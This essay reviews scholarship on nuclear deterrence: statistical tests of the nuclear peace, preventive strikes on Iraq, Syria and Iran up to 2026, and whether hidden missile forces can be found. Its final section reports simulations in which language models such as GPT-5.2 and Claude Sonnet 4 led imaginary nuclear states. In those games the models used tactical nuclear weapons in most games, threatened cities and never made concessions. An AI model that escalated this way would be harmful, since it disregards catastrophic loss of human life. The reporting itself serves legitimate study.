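Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, compared pairs of states year by year and found that militarized disputes and wars were more likely when only one state in a pair had nuclear weapons. When both had them, the odds of war fell sharply, though the two took more risks in minor disputes. Rauchhaus took this as support for the stability–instability paradox and thought the results confirmed some claims of both optimists and pessimists.

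Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, note that earlier work implied that pairs of nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight wars, a figure so large that it should have aroused suspicion. Using methods they considered more appropriate, they found that these pairs were not significantly less likely to go to war, and not significantly more or less belligerent in minor disputes. Pairs with one nuclear state had more low-level conflict but not more war. Bell and Miller argue that states expand their interests after getting the bomb and so have more to fight over. They found less evidence that states use the bomb as a shield while attacking stronger conventional powers, which is how many people interpret Pakistan's behaviour.

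Gartzke and Jo (2009), in *Bargaining, Nuclear Proliferation, and Interstate Disputes*, treated disputes as the outcome of bargaining. If a state gets the bomb and its rivals respond by conceding more, its influence grows but the number of fights may stay the same. They found roughly this pattern, with nuclear weapons raising a state's diplomatic status without much affecting whether it fought. Their estimate of the effect on diplomatic recognition was 0.168, about five times its standard error of 0.033. Fox and colleagues got identical numbers in 2020 when they reran Gartzke and Jo's code on the same data. This confirms the calculations but doesn't show that the weapons caused the recognition.

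Michael Horowitz's *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons and International Conflict* (2009) examined how long each state had owned nuclear weapons and found that new nuclear states were more prone to disputes than established ones. This fits Waltz's view that states need time to learn to live with the weapons. It also fits Sagan's worry about new arsenals, since there will always be some inexperienced owners as long as the weapons keep spreading.

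### A sample with almost no wars

Bailo and Goldsmith's *No paradox here?* (2021) illustrates how little evidence there is. Its data cover 167 countries from 1954 to 2010, with one observation for each pair of countries in each year.

| Nuclear states in the pair | Number of pairs | Pair-years | Average conflict level (0 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13,813 | 513,622 | 0.01 |
| One | 1,627 | 51,484 | 0.04 |
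| Two | 44 | 1,115 | 0.25 |

In 99.5 per cent of pair-years, the two states had no militarized dispute, meaning no threat, display or use of force between them. Wars were much rarer than disputes.

The usual model for rare yes-or-no events cannot give a finite estimate for a group in which the event never happens. It estimates a coefficient b for nuclear pairs and multiplies the odds of war by e^b. If no nuclear pair has fought a war, the fit keeps improving as b becomes more negative, without limit. The software has to stop searching at some value, and the estimate depends partly on where it stops. A pair that is 2.7 million times less likely to fight corresponds to a b of about −14.8. If the search had continued to −20, the factor would have been 485 million. Statisticians call this problem separation, and a huge estimate like this is a typical symptom.

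Statistical corrections can pull such estimates back to plausible values. Bailo and Goldsmith doubt that the corrections are enough here, because these methods still require a reasonable number of positive cases, and very few pairs of nuclear states were ever likely to fight each other.

Suppose that ordinary pairs fight one war every 10,000 pair-years. If nuclear weapons made no difference, we would expect about 0.11 wars in the 1,115 nuclear pair-years, so zero wars would be the most likely result. If Kargil is counted as a war, the rate among nuclear pairs becomes one in 1,115, about nine times the ordinary rate. Coding one conflict differently can therefore make nuclear weapons appear to cause war rather than prevent it entirely.

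Kargil is close to the 1,000 battle deaths that the standard definition of a war requires. Bailo and Goldsmith cite the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's finding that the fighting killed more than that. Karl puts Indian deaths at 474, so at least 526 Pakistanis would have to have died for Kargil to qualify, and there is no firm count of Pakistani deaths. There are few other cases to offset an error in classifying Kargil. Morris, in a monograph for the US Army's staff college, counted only two direct conflicts between nuclear powers, Kargil and the Sino-Soviet fighting of 1969. The four days of fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 killed fewer than 200 people, by Clary's estimate, so they would not count as a war.

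Looking only at India and Pakistan avoids irrelevant pairs of countries but leaves even less data. They fought three wars in the 43 years from 1947 to 1989. At that rate, we would expect about 1.5 wars in the 21 years from 1990, when researchers usually date Pakistan's bomb, to 2010. There was one war if Kargil counts and none if it does not. If nuclear weapons had not changed the underlying rate, the chance of at most one war would have been 57 per cent and the chance of none 23 per cent, so neither result would be surprising.

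### Which states get the bomb, and which crises happen

States that acquire nuclear weapons mostly do so because they have dangerous enemies, so they would probably have had more disputes than other countries even without them. Gartzke and Jo tried to correct for this by modelling the decision to acquire the weapons as well as its effects. Beardsley and Asal found that states with nuclear weapons programmes were more prone to crises. This is consistent with danger leading states to seek nuclear weapons, but a programme can also provoke a crisis.

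This bias can be large enough to reverse the result. In a hypothetical world, 100 pairs of bitter rivals each have a 4 per cent chance of a serious dispute in any year, and 9,900 quiet pairs each have a 0.01 per cent chance. Ten of the rival pairs acquire nuclear weapons, which halve their risk to 2 per cent. The average risk among all the other pairs is about 0.046 per cent. A researcher who compared the two groups would find that nuclear pairs were more than 40 times as likely to have a dispute, and might conclude that the weapons had greatly increased the risk when they had halved it.

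Researchers can adjust only for differences they can measure, such as distance, alliances and past disputes. Bailo and Goldsmith object that pooling all pairs of countries gives Botswana and Costa Rica as much weight as India and Pakistan. Their own figures show that the nuclear group is also uneven, so an average effect across it mostly reflects a handful of rivalries. If each pair's average conflict level is multiplied by its number of years, five of the 44 nuclear pairs account for roughly 85 per cent of all the conflict. India and Pakistan alone account for about a quarter, but for only 2 per cent of the pair-years. The data show no conflict in 25 of the pairs, including Britain and France.

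Studies of crises can also miss successful deterrence, because a government deterred by nuclear weapons may never start a crisis. Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis*, explain that a challenger knows much about the defender's strength and allows for it before acting. Its decision to go ahead therefore suggests that it expected to succeed or cared a great deal about the issue. If nuclear weapons deter 90 out of 100 potential challengers, a crisis dataset contains only the other ten. Those ten may be unusually determined, so the weapons could look useless in the data even though they had deterred most challengers.

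The 2024 study examined 300 crises from 1963 to 2019 and found that states were more likely to respond in kind, whether with force or restraint, when the stakes were low. In these low-stakes crises, governments could not count on a sharp early escalation to make the other side back down. This fits Trachtenberg's doubts about Waltz better than the hope that the prospect of a wider war will quickly calm everyone, although the finding is about crises in general rather than nuclear ones.

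### Comparing a pair with its imaginary twin

Bailo and Goldsmith tried to solve the comparison problem with synthetic control. For each nuclear rivalry, they took between 17 and 27 other pairs of countries with a similar history of conflict. They then used 21 predictors, such as military strength, trade and distance, to find the weighted mixture of those pairs that best matched the rivalry's record before both sides had the bomb. They used the mixture's later record to estimate what would have happened in the rivalry if the two sides had not both acquired the bomb.

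Only three rivalries had enough earlier data. India and Pakistan had more conflict after 1990 than their synthetic control, as the stability–instability paradox predicts. China and India did not have more conflict than theirs after 1988, nor did North Korea and the United States after 2006. In the study's reading, Powell's theory predicts more conflict where the weaker state cares more about the dispute, as in Kashmir and Korea, and less where neither state cares very much, as on the Chinese–Indian border. The India–Pakistan and China–India results fit this prediction. The Korean result does not, but the study treats it cautiously because there were few years of data after 2006.

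Even the result for India and Pakistan has an obvious rival explanation: the insurgency in Kashmir, which began in the late 1980s, shortly before the two became a nuclear pair in the data. A mixture of other countries could match their earlier record without having a similar uprising. The method would then attribute to nuclear weapons some violence that started for other reasons.

Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, compares nuclear pairs such as India and Pakistan with one another rather than with non-nuclear pairs such as Botswana and Costa Rica. He treats a relationship as unstable when either side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons, and his model implies that such instability makes conventional war much less likely. If this is right, the survivable forces that Waltz wanted make nuclear war less likely but conventional war more likely. Any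 test has to rely on a few dozen nuclear pairs, and more than half of those in Bailo and Goldsmith's data had no conflict.

### Historians against regressions

Waltz also claimed that once a state has enough survivable weapons, more warheads make no difference. Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown University, tested this on crises between nuclear states and found that the side with the larger arsenal tended to win. *Survivability not Superiority* (Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev, 2013) corrected coding errors in his data and found that his conclusion was overconfident and extremely sensitive to how he coded the cases. In a set of reviews of Kroenig's later book (Goldgeier, Glaser and colleagues, 2019, *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 25*), Charles Glaser argued that in many crises between nuclear powers nobody considers using the weapons, so the size of the arsenals could hardly have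 decided the outcome. Two other reviewers pointed out that India was restrained at Kargil despite its nuclear advantage, and that China took risks in 1969 despite the Soviet Union's nuclear advantage.

Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2013 that nuclear states were generally no better than other states at coercion. This supports Waltz's view that nuclear weapons are poor tools for blackmail.

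The historian Francis Gavin (2014), in *What We Do, and Why it Matters*, argued that both studies' samples, of 52 and 210 cases, were small and mixed together events that had little in common. Some, such as crises over Haiti and El Salvador, may have had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. Scholars do not agree on what makes a crisis nuclear, or on whether a two-week crisis is one observation or many, since leaders learn during it. Gavin accepted that averages are useful for a question like whether smoking causes cancer. But in nuclear crises he was interested in the outliers, above all the confrontation over Berlin and Cuba between 1958 and 1962, which he thought these methods could not explain.

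The dispute over statistical work did not divide scholars into the usual camps of optimists and pessimists. Good Authority's *How worried should U.S. policymakers be about nuclear blackmail?* lists Sagan and Narang among the sceptics of such work, while Erik Gartzke thought it was flawed but still better than the alternatives. Sechser and Fuhrmann defended their approach but agreed that our understanding of the politics of nuclear weapons is surprisingly tenuous.

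Gavin's point about outliers is persuasive, since one nuclear war would matter more than hundreds of peaceful crises. Scholars cannot always establish causes from documents either. Bailo and Goldsmith cite two leading scholars of South Asia who explained India's restraint at Kargil in opposite ways. Paul Kapur quoted India's army chief as saying the government wanted international support. Sumit Ganguly dismissed that explanation and inferred, without any direct statement from Indian leaders, that they feared Pakistan's bomb.

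### How much 77 peaceful years can prove

Every test of whether the weapons prevent nuclear war runs into the same limit, which is that there has been none to study since the Soviet Union became the second nuclear state in 1949. Suppose that the risk of nuclear war is the same each year, p, and that the years are independent. The chance of 77 years without one is (1 − p)^77. To find the highest risk compatible with the record at 95 per cent confidence, set this equal to 5 per cent:

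p = 1 − 0.05^(1/77) ≈ 0.038.

If the yearly risk of nuclear war were above 3.8 per cent, a peace this long would have had less than a one in twenty chance of occurring. The record is compatible with a risk of zero, but also with a risk just below 3.8 per cent, which would make a nuclear war more likely than not within 18 years.

When Waltz appealed to the peaceful record in 1981, it covered the 32 years since the first Soviet test, and the same calculation gave an upper limit of 8.9 per cent. The record since then has supported his argument, but it has only somewhat more than halved the limit. If the peaceful record continues, it will not rule out a 1 per cent annual risk until about 2247.

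The record is evidence against the view that nuclear war is likely within a decade or two. If the annual risk had been 5 per cent, the chance of 77 years without nuclear war would have been only 2 per cent. Sagan's prediction that deterrence will eventually fail is compatible with a lower risk. At 1 per cent a year, the chance would have been 46 per cent, and at 0.1 per cent, 93 per cent. The record therefore favours an annual risk of 0.1 per cent over 1 per cent by only two to one, although the difference between them matters greatly over centuries.

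Narang and Sagan discuss another reason for caution, the possibility that no nuclear state since 1945 has faced a threat grave enough to make it seriously consider using the weapons. If fear of the weapons kept leaders out of such situations, the peaceful record supports Waltz's argument. If the situations simply did not arise, most of the 77 years did not test that argument.

The risk is also unlikely to have been constant while the number of nuclear states grew from two to nine. If it is instead constant for each pair of nuclear states, the upper limit can be calculated from the number of pair-years without a nuclear war. Bailo and Goldsmith's 1,115 pair-years, plus 36 pairs in each of the 16 years since, make about 1,690, which puts the limit at 0.18 per cent a year for each pair. The limit for all 36 pairs together is 6.2 per cent a year, well above the limit from the simpler calculation,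 because most past years had fewer pairs. A tenth nuclear state would add nine pairs and raise the limit to 7.7 per cent. But this calculation assumes that Britain and France are as dangerous to each other as India and Pakistan, and the change in risk would depend far more on who the tenth state's enemies were.

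## Preventive strikes and the search for hidden forces, 1981 to 2026

Comparing nuclear and non-nuclear states reveals little about the years when a government is trying to get its first bomb and its rivals are deciding whether to stop it. Waltz thought that attacks on nuclear programmes were rarely worth making, because the victim could rebuild, and that a state with a few warheads could easily hide them. Since 1981 Israel and the United States have bombed nuclear programmes in three countries, and armed forces have acquired much better means of finding hidden weapons.

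### Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that France had built for Iraq and that had not yet started operating. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. The reactor was an easy target, a single building above ground at a known site, and Iraq could not replace it without French help, which it never received.

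After the strike, Iraq still had its scientists, its money and its motive. Saddam Hussein's government secretly turned to enriching uranium, a different route to the bomb, with a much larger staff. The Norwegian political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that the programme lacked direction until the attack gave it a purpose. Defenders of the strike can answer that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait nine years later.

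The 1991 Gulf War showed how much a bombing campaign can miss. In his chapter of the 2022 book edited by Narang and Sagan, Clary notes that UN inspectors identified 21 nuclear-related sites in the month after the war. American planners had known of only eight when the fighting stopped, although they had been watching Iraq closely for months. The inspectors, who could enter the buildings, dismantled much of what the bombers had missed.

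A preventive strike can delay a state's bomb but make the state more likely to build one eventually. Suppose that over the next twenty years a state has a 40 per cent chance of building a bomb if its rival leaves it alone, and that the bomb would be ready after five years. The rival can expect to face a nuclear-armed enemy for 0.4 × 15 = 6 of those years. Now suppose that an attack delays the bomb until year ten but makes the government so determined that the chance rises to 80 per cent. The expected time rises to 0.8 × 10 = 8 years. The attack shortens that time only if the chance afterwards stays below 60 per cent.

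Syria offers the best evidence for preventive strikes. On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a nearly finished reactor in the eastern desert, which American officials said North Korea had helped to build. Syria denied that the building was a reactor, cleared the rubble and put up another building on the site. As far as anyone knows, it never restarted the program. Israel's silence about the strike, which lasted until 2018, made it easier for President Assad not to retaliate. The Islamic State overran the area in 2014, so the attack may also have kept a reactor out of its hands. But Syria had relied on foreign help for its one reactor, and within four years of the strike it was in a civil war. Waltz's warning that a country can rebuild after an attack applies better to one with its own experts and industry.

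### The strikes on Iran in June 2025

Iran had spent decades learning to enrich uranium and had spread the work over many sites, including a plant inside a mountain at Fordow. Israel attacked from 13 to 24 June 2025, and on 22 June the United States bombed three of the sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes for the United Nations, had been monitoring Iran's declared facilities. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the attacks affected seven facilities that had held declared nuclear material, as well as an unfinished reactor, while thirteen other facilities were unaffected. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating.

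The uranium itself was harder to destroy. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent when the attacks began. This means that 60 per cent of it was uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the explosion in a bomb. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90 per cent uranium-235. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, told reporters that the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*.

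The step from 60 to 90 per cent enrichment is smaller than it looks. Natural uranium contains about 14,000 atoms of uranium-238 for every 100 atoms of uranium-235. At 60 per cent enrichment, about 67 of those 14,000 remain, and at 90 per cent about 11. Iran had therefore removed more than 99 per cent of the atoms it would have to remove before the bombing began, and a small hidden plant could remove the rest.

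Iran had kept some of this uranium in tunnels at Isfahan. Diplomats told The Jerusalem Post that the strikes had hit the entrance but seemed to have left the complex largely unharmed, and in early 2026 satellite images showed regular traffic there. Vice President Vance admitted the day after the American attack that the U.S. government did not know whether the attack had destroyed the stock, according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*.

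Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. In November 2026, the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Iran suspended cooperation with the agency on 2 July 2025. It agreed to procedures for new inspections in September but cancelled the agreement in November. Its officials said the damage had stopped enrichment, but Grossi thought it could resume within months. Edwin Lyman, a nuclear safety expert at the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued in Axios' *What to know about Iran's uranium stockpiles* (2026) that the attacks might have made the danger greater than it would have been if inspectors had full access. Inspectors did not have full access before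 the war either, as Iran had kept them out of its centrifuge workshops since February 2021. However, they had been able to measure the uranium, which they could not find after the war.

### The war of 2026

On 28 February 2026, two days after American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The IAEA saw damage to the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz and severe damage to a plant that made heavy water, which some reactors use. Iran reported several attacks on the site of its nuclear power station at Bushehr, and satellite images showed damage to a structure about 350 metres from the reactor.

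Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* quotes Ellie Geranmayeh, an Iran specialist at the European Council on Foreign Relations, who thought the capability was "largely still there". By November 2026 Iran had not let inspectors into the bombed sites, and the agency had inspected only Bushehr in the previous quarter.

Waltz had written that an attacker must be ready to strike again or occupy the country. The first campaign against Iran lasted twelve days, and a second followed eight months later. This supports his view that such attacks are difficult, but not his expectation that the difficulty would discourage governments from attacking. Israel and the United States may have been willing to settle for delaying an Iranian bomb, and they have had some success in that, since nobody has shown that Iran has one. Whether the delay was worth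 two wars depends on what Iran does with the uranium.

### Waltz's case for an Iranian bomb

In 2012, a year before his death, Waltz published an article in Foreign Affairs called "Why Iran Should Get the Bomb". He described three ways the crisis over Iran's nuclear program could end. Sanctions and diplomacy might persuade Iran to give up its pursuit of a weapon, which he thought unlikely. Iran might stop just short of a weapon, keeping the ability to build one quickly. Or it might test a bomb, which Waltz thought would probably be best for the region.

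Waltz argued that Israel's nuclear monopoly was the main source of instability. No other region had a lone nuclear state, and Israel had prolonged the imbalance by bombing Iraq and Syria, but he thought it could not last. An Iranian bomb would restore the balance, and each side would then deter the other. Waltz regarded Iran's rulers as sane men who wanted to survive. He did not expect them to give a bomb to terrorists, because they could not control the terrorists and others might trace the weapon back to Iran. He also did not expect Iran's neighbours to rush for the bomb, since they had not done so when Israel acquired it in the 1960s, even though several of them were at war with Israel.

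Colin Kahl, who had recently left a Pentagon post on the Middle East, replied that Iran's leaders were probably not suicidal but could still be dangerous. He expected them to support militant groups more boldly once nuclear weapons protected them, as the stability–instability paradox implies. Dov Zakheim, another former Pentagon official, thought the risk that more countries would follow Iran was unacceptable. Mearsheimer agreed with Waltz that a nuclear Iran would make the region more stable. Charles Freilich, a former Israeli deputy national security adviser, later worried that extremists might get the weapons if the regime changed. Waltz's article does not address that problem, because a theory about what states want cannot predict who will control the weapons when a state breaks up.

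The article was perceptive about what might happen if Iran became able to build a bomb but did not build one. Waltz warned that Israel would fear this ability less than an actual bomb, so it would continue its sabotage and assassinations against the programme, and Iran might then conclude that only a real weapon would protect it. In June 2025 Iran had enough highly enriched uranium for several bombs but no known bomb, and its stockpile alarmed its enemies without deterring them from attacking.

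Israel's nuclear weapons did not deter Iran from firing hundreds of ballistic missiles at it during the war of June 2025. Waltz might have said that Iran was responding to an attack and was not threatening to conquer Israel. But his critics can fairly ask why Iran and Israel, already used to exchanging missiles, would stop if both had nuclear weapons.

### North Korea on the other side of the threshold

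North Korea has carried out six nuclear tests without being attacked. Jeffrey Lewis and Ankit Panda, in their chapter of Narang and Sagan's book, find its survival in 2006 puzzling. That July a long-range missile failed, and in October its first nuclear test produced a disappointing explosion, probably under two kilotons. North Korea had announced that it wanted the bomb and shown that it could not yet build a good one, which should have made this the ideal moment for a preventive war.

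Lewis and Panda give several reasons why the United States did not strike North Korea. American forces were fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, Washington was also occupied with Iran, and South Korea's president strongly preferred diplomacy. The Bush administration had also treated North Korea as a nuclear power for years. In 2002 Colin Powell, then secretary of state, dismissed concern that North Korea might extract more plutonium, asking what it would do with "another two or three nuclear weapons". American intelligence agencies thought it already had one or possibly two. A few months later the United States invaded Iraq over a weapons programme that turned out not to exist.

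North Korea's case supports Waltz's claim that a deterrent only has to appear to work. From 2007, American and South Korean officials described North Korea's Musudan missile as deployed, though it had never been flown. The first four flight tests, in 2016, failed. By November 2017, North Korea had tested a hydrogen bomb of about 200 kilotons and a missile that could reach the whole United States. Kim Jong Un announced that his nuclear force was complete, although that missile had flown only once.

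Still, the bomb may not explain all of this. North Korean artillery could hit Seoul long before 2006, and China was allied with North Korea and worried about their shared border. Iran had missiles and allied militias, but Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, the strongest of the militias, before June 2025. North Korea might therefore have been safer than Iran even if neither had come close to building a bomb.

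The wider record suggests that states have so far been in much greater danger of preventive attack before their first weapon than while their arsenals were crude or vulnerable. By Clary's count, the nine nuclear states took a median of 16 years after their first working device to deploy missiles in silos, on mobile launchers or at sea that could reach their main enemy. Israel needed six years and India 21. China had missiles in silos after 17, but Clary thinks it had no truly survivable missile until the late 2000s, more than four decades after its first test. All nine had exposed forces for years, and no enemy tried to destroy them. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no bomb when Israel and the United States attacked.

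This supports Waltz's argument about states that already have nuclear weapons but weakens his argument for letting more states acquire them, since each new one must first get through the dangerous years. Narang and Sagan suggest that the countries that failed to get the bomb (they list Iraq, Iran, Syria and Libya) may have disrupted the world more than those that succeeded. A balance between Israel and Iran might be stable once it existed, but Waltz did not explain in his article how Iran could reach it without a war, and two wars have already happened.

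### Whether more states should have the bomb

Western leaders disagree with Waltz about Iran. G7 leaders declared in June 2025 that it must never have a nuclear weapon, and NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, took the same position in March 2026. Other governments may have learned a different lesson. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, and eight years later Western aircraft helped overthrow its ruler. A government that compares Libya and Iran with North Korea has equally strong reasons to want a bomb and to hide its work on one.

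America's allies worry mainly about whether Washington would still defend them. In March 2025 the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament that Poland should pursue the most modern capabilities, including nuclear ones, and President Macron opened a debate on using France's nuclear weapons to protect its European allies. In opinion polls, about three-quarters of South Koreans favour having their own bomb, although President Lee Jae-myung has said his country will keep to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

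Some scholars again favour selective spread, as Mearsheimer did in the 1990s. In Foreign Affairs in 2025, Moritz Graefrath and Mark Raymond argued that Canada, Germany and Japan should acquire nuclear weapons. These are rich democracies with firm civilian control, so most of Sagan's reasons for expecting trouble in new nuclear states apply to them only weakly. The transition could still be dangerous, because Russia or China might consider attacking a German or Japanese programme. The American guarantee would be the best protection against such an attack, but Germany or Japan would have started the programme because that guarantee was weak.

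### Why silos no longer protect missiles

Waltz thought that a state could easily keep its warheads safe once it had them. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have argued that technology is making this harder. States have mostly protected their arsenals by hardening, for instance by putting missiles in concrete silos, and by concealment. Lieber and Press think that accurate missiles have defeated hardening and that new sensors have made concealment much harder.

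The effect of accuracy is easy to calculate. Let R be the distance within which an explosion destroys a silo, and C the radius of the circle around the target in which half the missiles land. A missile that works properly then destroys the silo with probability

1 − 0.5^((R/C)²).

If R and C are both 200 metres, a missile has a 50 per cent chance of destroying a silo. Halving C to 100 metres raises that to about 94 per cent. An attacker who fires one missile at each of ten silos then has a 52 per cent chance of destroying all ten, compared with 0.1 per cent when C is 200 metres. With two missiles per silo, and independent results, the chance of destroying all ten is 96 per cent.

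Clary largely accepts this part of the argument. He adds that the United States has fitted many of its submarine missiles with fuzes that adjust the height of the explosion if a missile is slightly off course, which makes the missiles far more effective against silos. But only the United States, Russia and China keep missiles in silos. For smaller arsenals the greater danger is to the bunkers and caves where mobile launchers shelter in peacetime.

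### Looking for a truck among millions

Most nuclear states now rely on moving their weapons around to protect them. Lieber and Press point out that radar satellites can produce detailed images of a parked launcher and show that a moving vehicle is the size of a truck. They suggest that, with so much at stake, this might be enough information for an attack.

Clary objects that a search for mobile missile launchers would turn up far too many ordinary vehicles. He updates a 2001 RAND model for hunting Chinese missiles with more recent vehicle numbers. In the model, China has 100 launchers, ten of which are moving at any moment. Software examines radar images of moving vehicles and recognizes a launcher 80 per cent of the time. It mistakes an ordinary truck for a launcher 20 per cent of the time, and a car 5 per cent of the time. It finds eight launchers, along with more than 1.4 million ordinary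 cars and trucks, or about 180,000 false alarms for each real target. Closer radar images of all the suspected launchers would take about 135 hours. The other 90 launchers are standing still, so a search for moving vehicles would miss them.

Past hunts for hidden forces were no more successful. In the 1991 Gulf War, American aircrews saw 42 launches of Iraqi Scud missiles but attacked after only eight, and may not have destroyed a single launcher. In 1999 NATO first thought it had destroyed 150 Serbian tanks. It later reduced the figure to 93, and one former NATO officer put it as low as 12. The Serbs had made decoys with milk cartons that showed up on radar and containers of water that warmed in the sun. Such decoys cost almost nothing compared with the sensors needed to tell them from real weapons.

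The size of the country also matters. Clary assumes that an aircraft has four minutes to reach a launcher after learning where it is, which lets each aircraft cover about 11,000 square kilometres. Eleven aircraft on patrol could therefore cover North Korea, with another 33 in transit or on the ground. Pakistan would require 80 on patrol and 240 in reserve, nearly half of India's ground-attack aircraft, and India has too few tankers to keep them flying. In either case the attacker would first have to defeat the enemy's air defences, which could take days or weeks.

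These figures are much more reassuring for China than for a small, poor state. North Korea has little territory and little traffic in which to hide a launcher, and its most powerful enemy has the best sensors in the world. Waltz's claim that hiding is easy is therefore weakest for the kind of state he had in mind, though North Korea's mountains, tunnels and decoys make its launchers harder to find.

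The safety of submarines depends even more on who is looking for them. Clary counted nearly 70 American nuclear-powered attack submarines in 2022, against ten Russian missile submarines, four Chinese and one experimental North Korean boat. During the Cold War the US Navy was fairly confident that it could follow most of the Soviet missile submarines at sea in peacetime, but less sure about a crisis, when many more would leave port. Each Chinese boat carries twelve missiles, so an attacker that lost track of one could lose twelve cities. A state whose enemies do not include the United States has much less reason to fear for its submarines.

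### What artificial intelligence might change

Better image recognition would reduce the false alarms, but it would have to improve greatly. Clary calculates that if the software mistook one ordinary vehicle in 10,000 for a launcher, there would be roughly 100 false alarms for every real launcher. On the same figures, the error rate would have to fall to about one in a million for half of the flagged vehicles to be launchers.

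An attacker could avoid this problem by watching the bases and following each launcher from the moment it leaves. The software would then need to track a few vehicles instead of picking them out from millions. Suppose each of ten launchers passes through 50 tunnels, clouds or traffic jams where the tracker might lose it. If the tracker has a 99 per cent chance of not losing a launcher each time, the chance of still knowing where all ten are is below 1 per cent. At 99.9 per cent, it is 61 per cent. A fairly modest improvement in tracking could make a small force much less secure, perhaps without its owner noticing.

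An attacker who wants to be 99 per cent sure of all ten, however, needs a tracker that fails no more than about once in 50,000 times, and the defender will be trying to make it fail. The defender might, for example, send several identical trucks into a tunnel together and have them leave by different exits. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argued in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI may help the side that hides at least as much as the side that searches, because the hiding side can use it to deceive the enemy's sensors and software. In a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani likewise doubted that AI would soon give any government enough confidence to attempt a disarming strike.

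As Waltz said, the hard part for an attacker is being confident that it has found every weapon. AI could find patterns that human analysts miss, but a leader who cannot check how it found them may trust the result less. A frightened government could also make the opposite mistake and believe that a system has found every weapon because it did well in exercises.

### The price of staying hidden

Clary concludes that hiding nuclear forces still costs much less than finding them, and that no leader in a crisis is likely to trust a disarming strike enough to order one. He worries most about how threatened states will respond. They will probably build somewhat more warheads and many more places to store them, keep their forces readier in peacetime, and send mobile launchers onto the roads sooner in a crisis. Some may decide to launch on warning.

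All but the last of these measures make the weapons harder to destroy, but all of them bring back dangers that Sagan described. More storage sites mean more guards to vet and more places for a thief to attack. Warheads that soldiers once kept in pieces have to be ready to move, and crews have to drive them along unfamiliar roads while the enemy is watching. Launching on warning would be most dangerous for India and Pakistan because they have so little warning time.

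## How AI models behave in simulated nuclear crises, 2024 to 2026

Software that looks for missile launchers only informs the leaders who decide whether to strike. A language model, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also recommend a strike or, in a simulation, order one. Since 2024, researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary nuclear states. These simulations bear on Waltz's premise that nuclear peace depends on rulers who shrink from the risk of catastrophic loss. He could reasonably assume that most people do, but it is much less obvious that language models do.

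*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early study, cited by most later work, in which five models from the time of GPT-4 acted for eight invented nations. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that each game opened in one of three situations, such as a neutral one or an invasion. All five models escalated unpredictably. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Developers have since replaced all five. Later studies confirm that models can escalate, but also show that escalation depends heavily on a game's goals, deadlines and wording.

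### A tournament of 21 crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. Payne based the two sides loosely on the superpowers around 1960. One had 1,944 nuclear warheads, while the other had 347 and a much larger army. In each turn, both models assessed the opponent, predicted its next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had moved.

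The models chose from a ladder of 30 options, an idea Payne took from the American strategist Herman Kahn. Eight were concessions, up to complete surrender, and one was a return to the positions before the crisis. Eleven were diplomatic, economic or conventional military pressure. The ten nuclear options began with an announcement that nuclear weapons were under consideration. They rose to a tactical strike on a military target, then a threat to destroy major cities, and finally an attack on the enemy's capital and population. Any nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of being accidentally escalated by one to three rungs, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

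The seven scenarios were a test of an alliance, a race for minerals, two challenges by a rising power to a declining one, fear of an imminent first strike, a threat to a regime's survival, and a standoff over strategic territory. Nine games had no deadline beyond a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, at which point the side with more territory won. A large enough territorial lead ended any game early.

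| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with threats to cities | Games with all-out attack | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. All-out attacks were rare. Gemini chose one deliberately. GPT-5.2 launched two, but only because the accident rule raised its chosen options, by one rung in one case and three in the other. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing badly. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), his summary of the study, Payne writes that the models expressed little horror at all-out nuclear war, although they had been reminded how devastating it would be.

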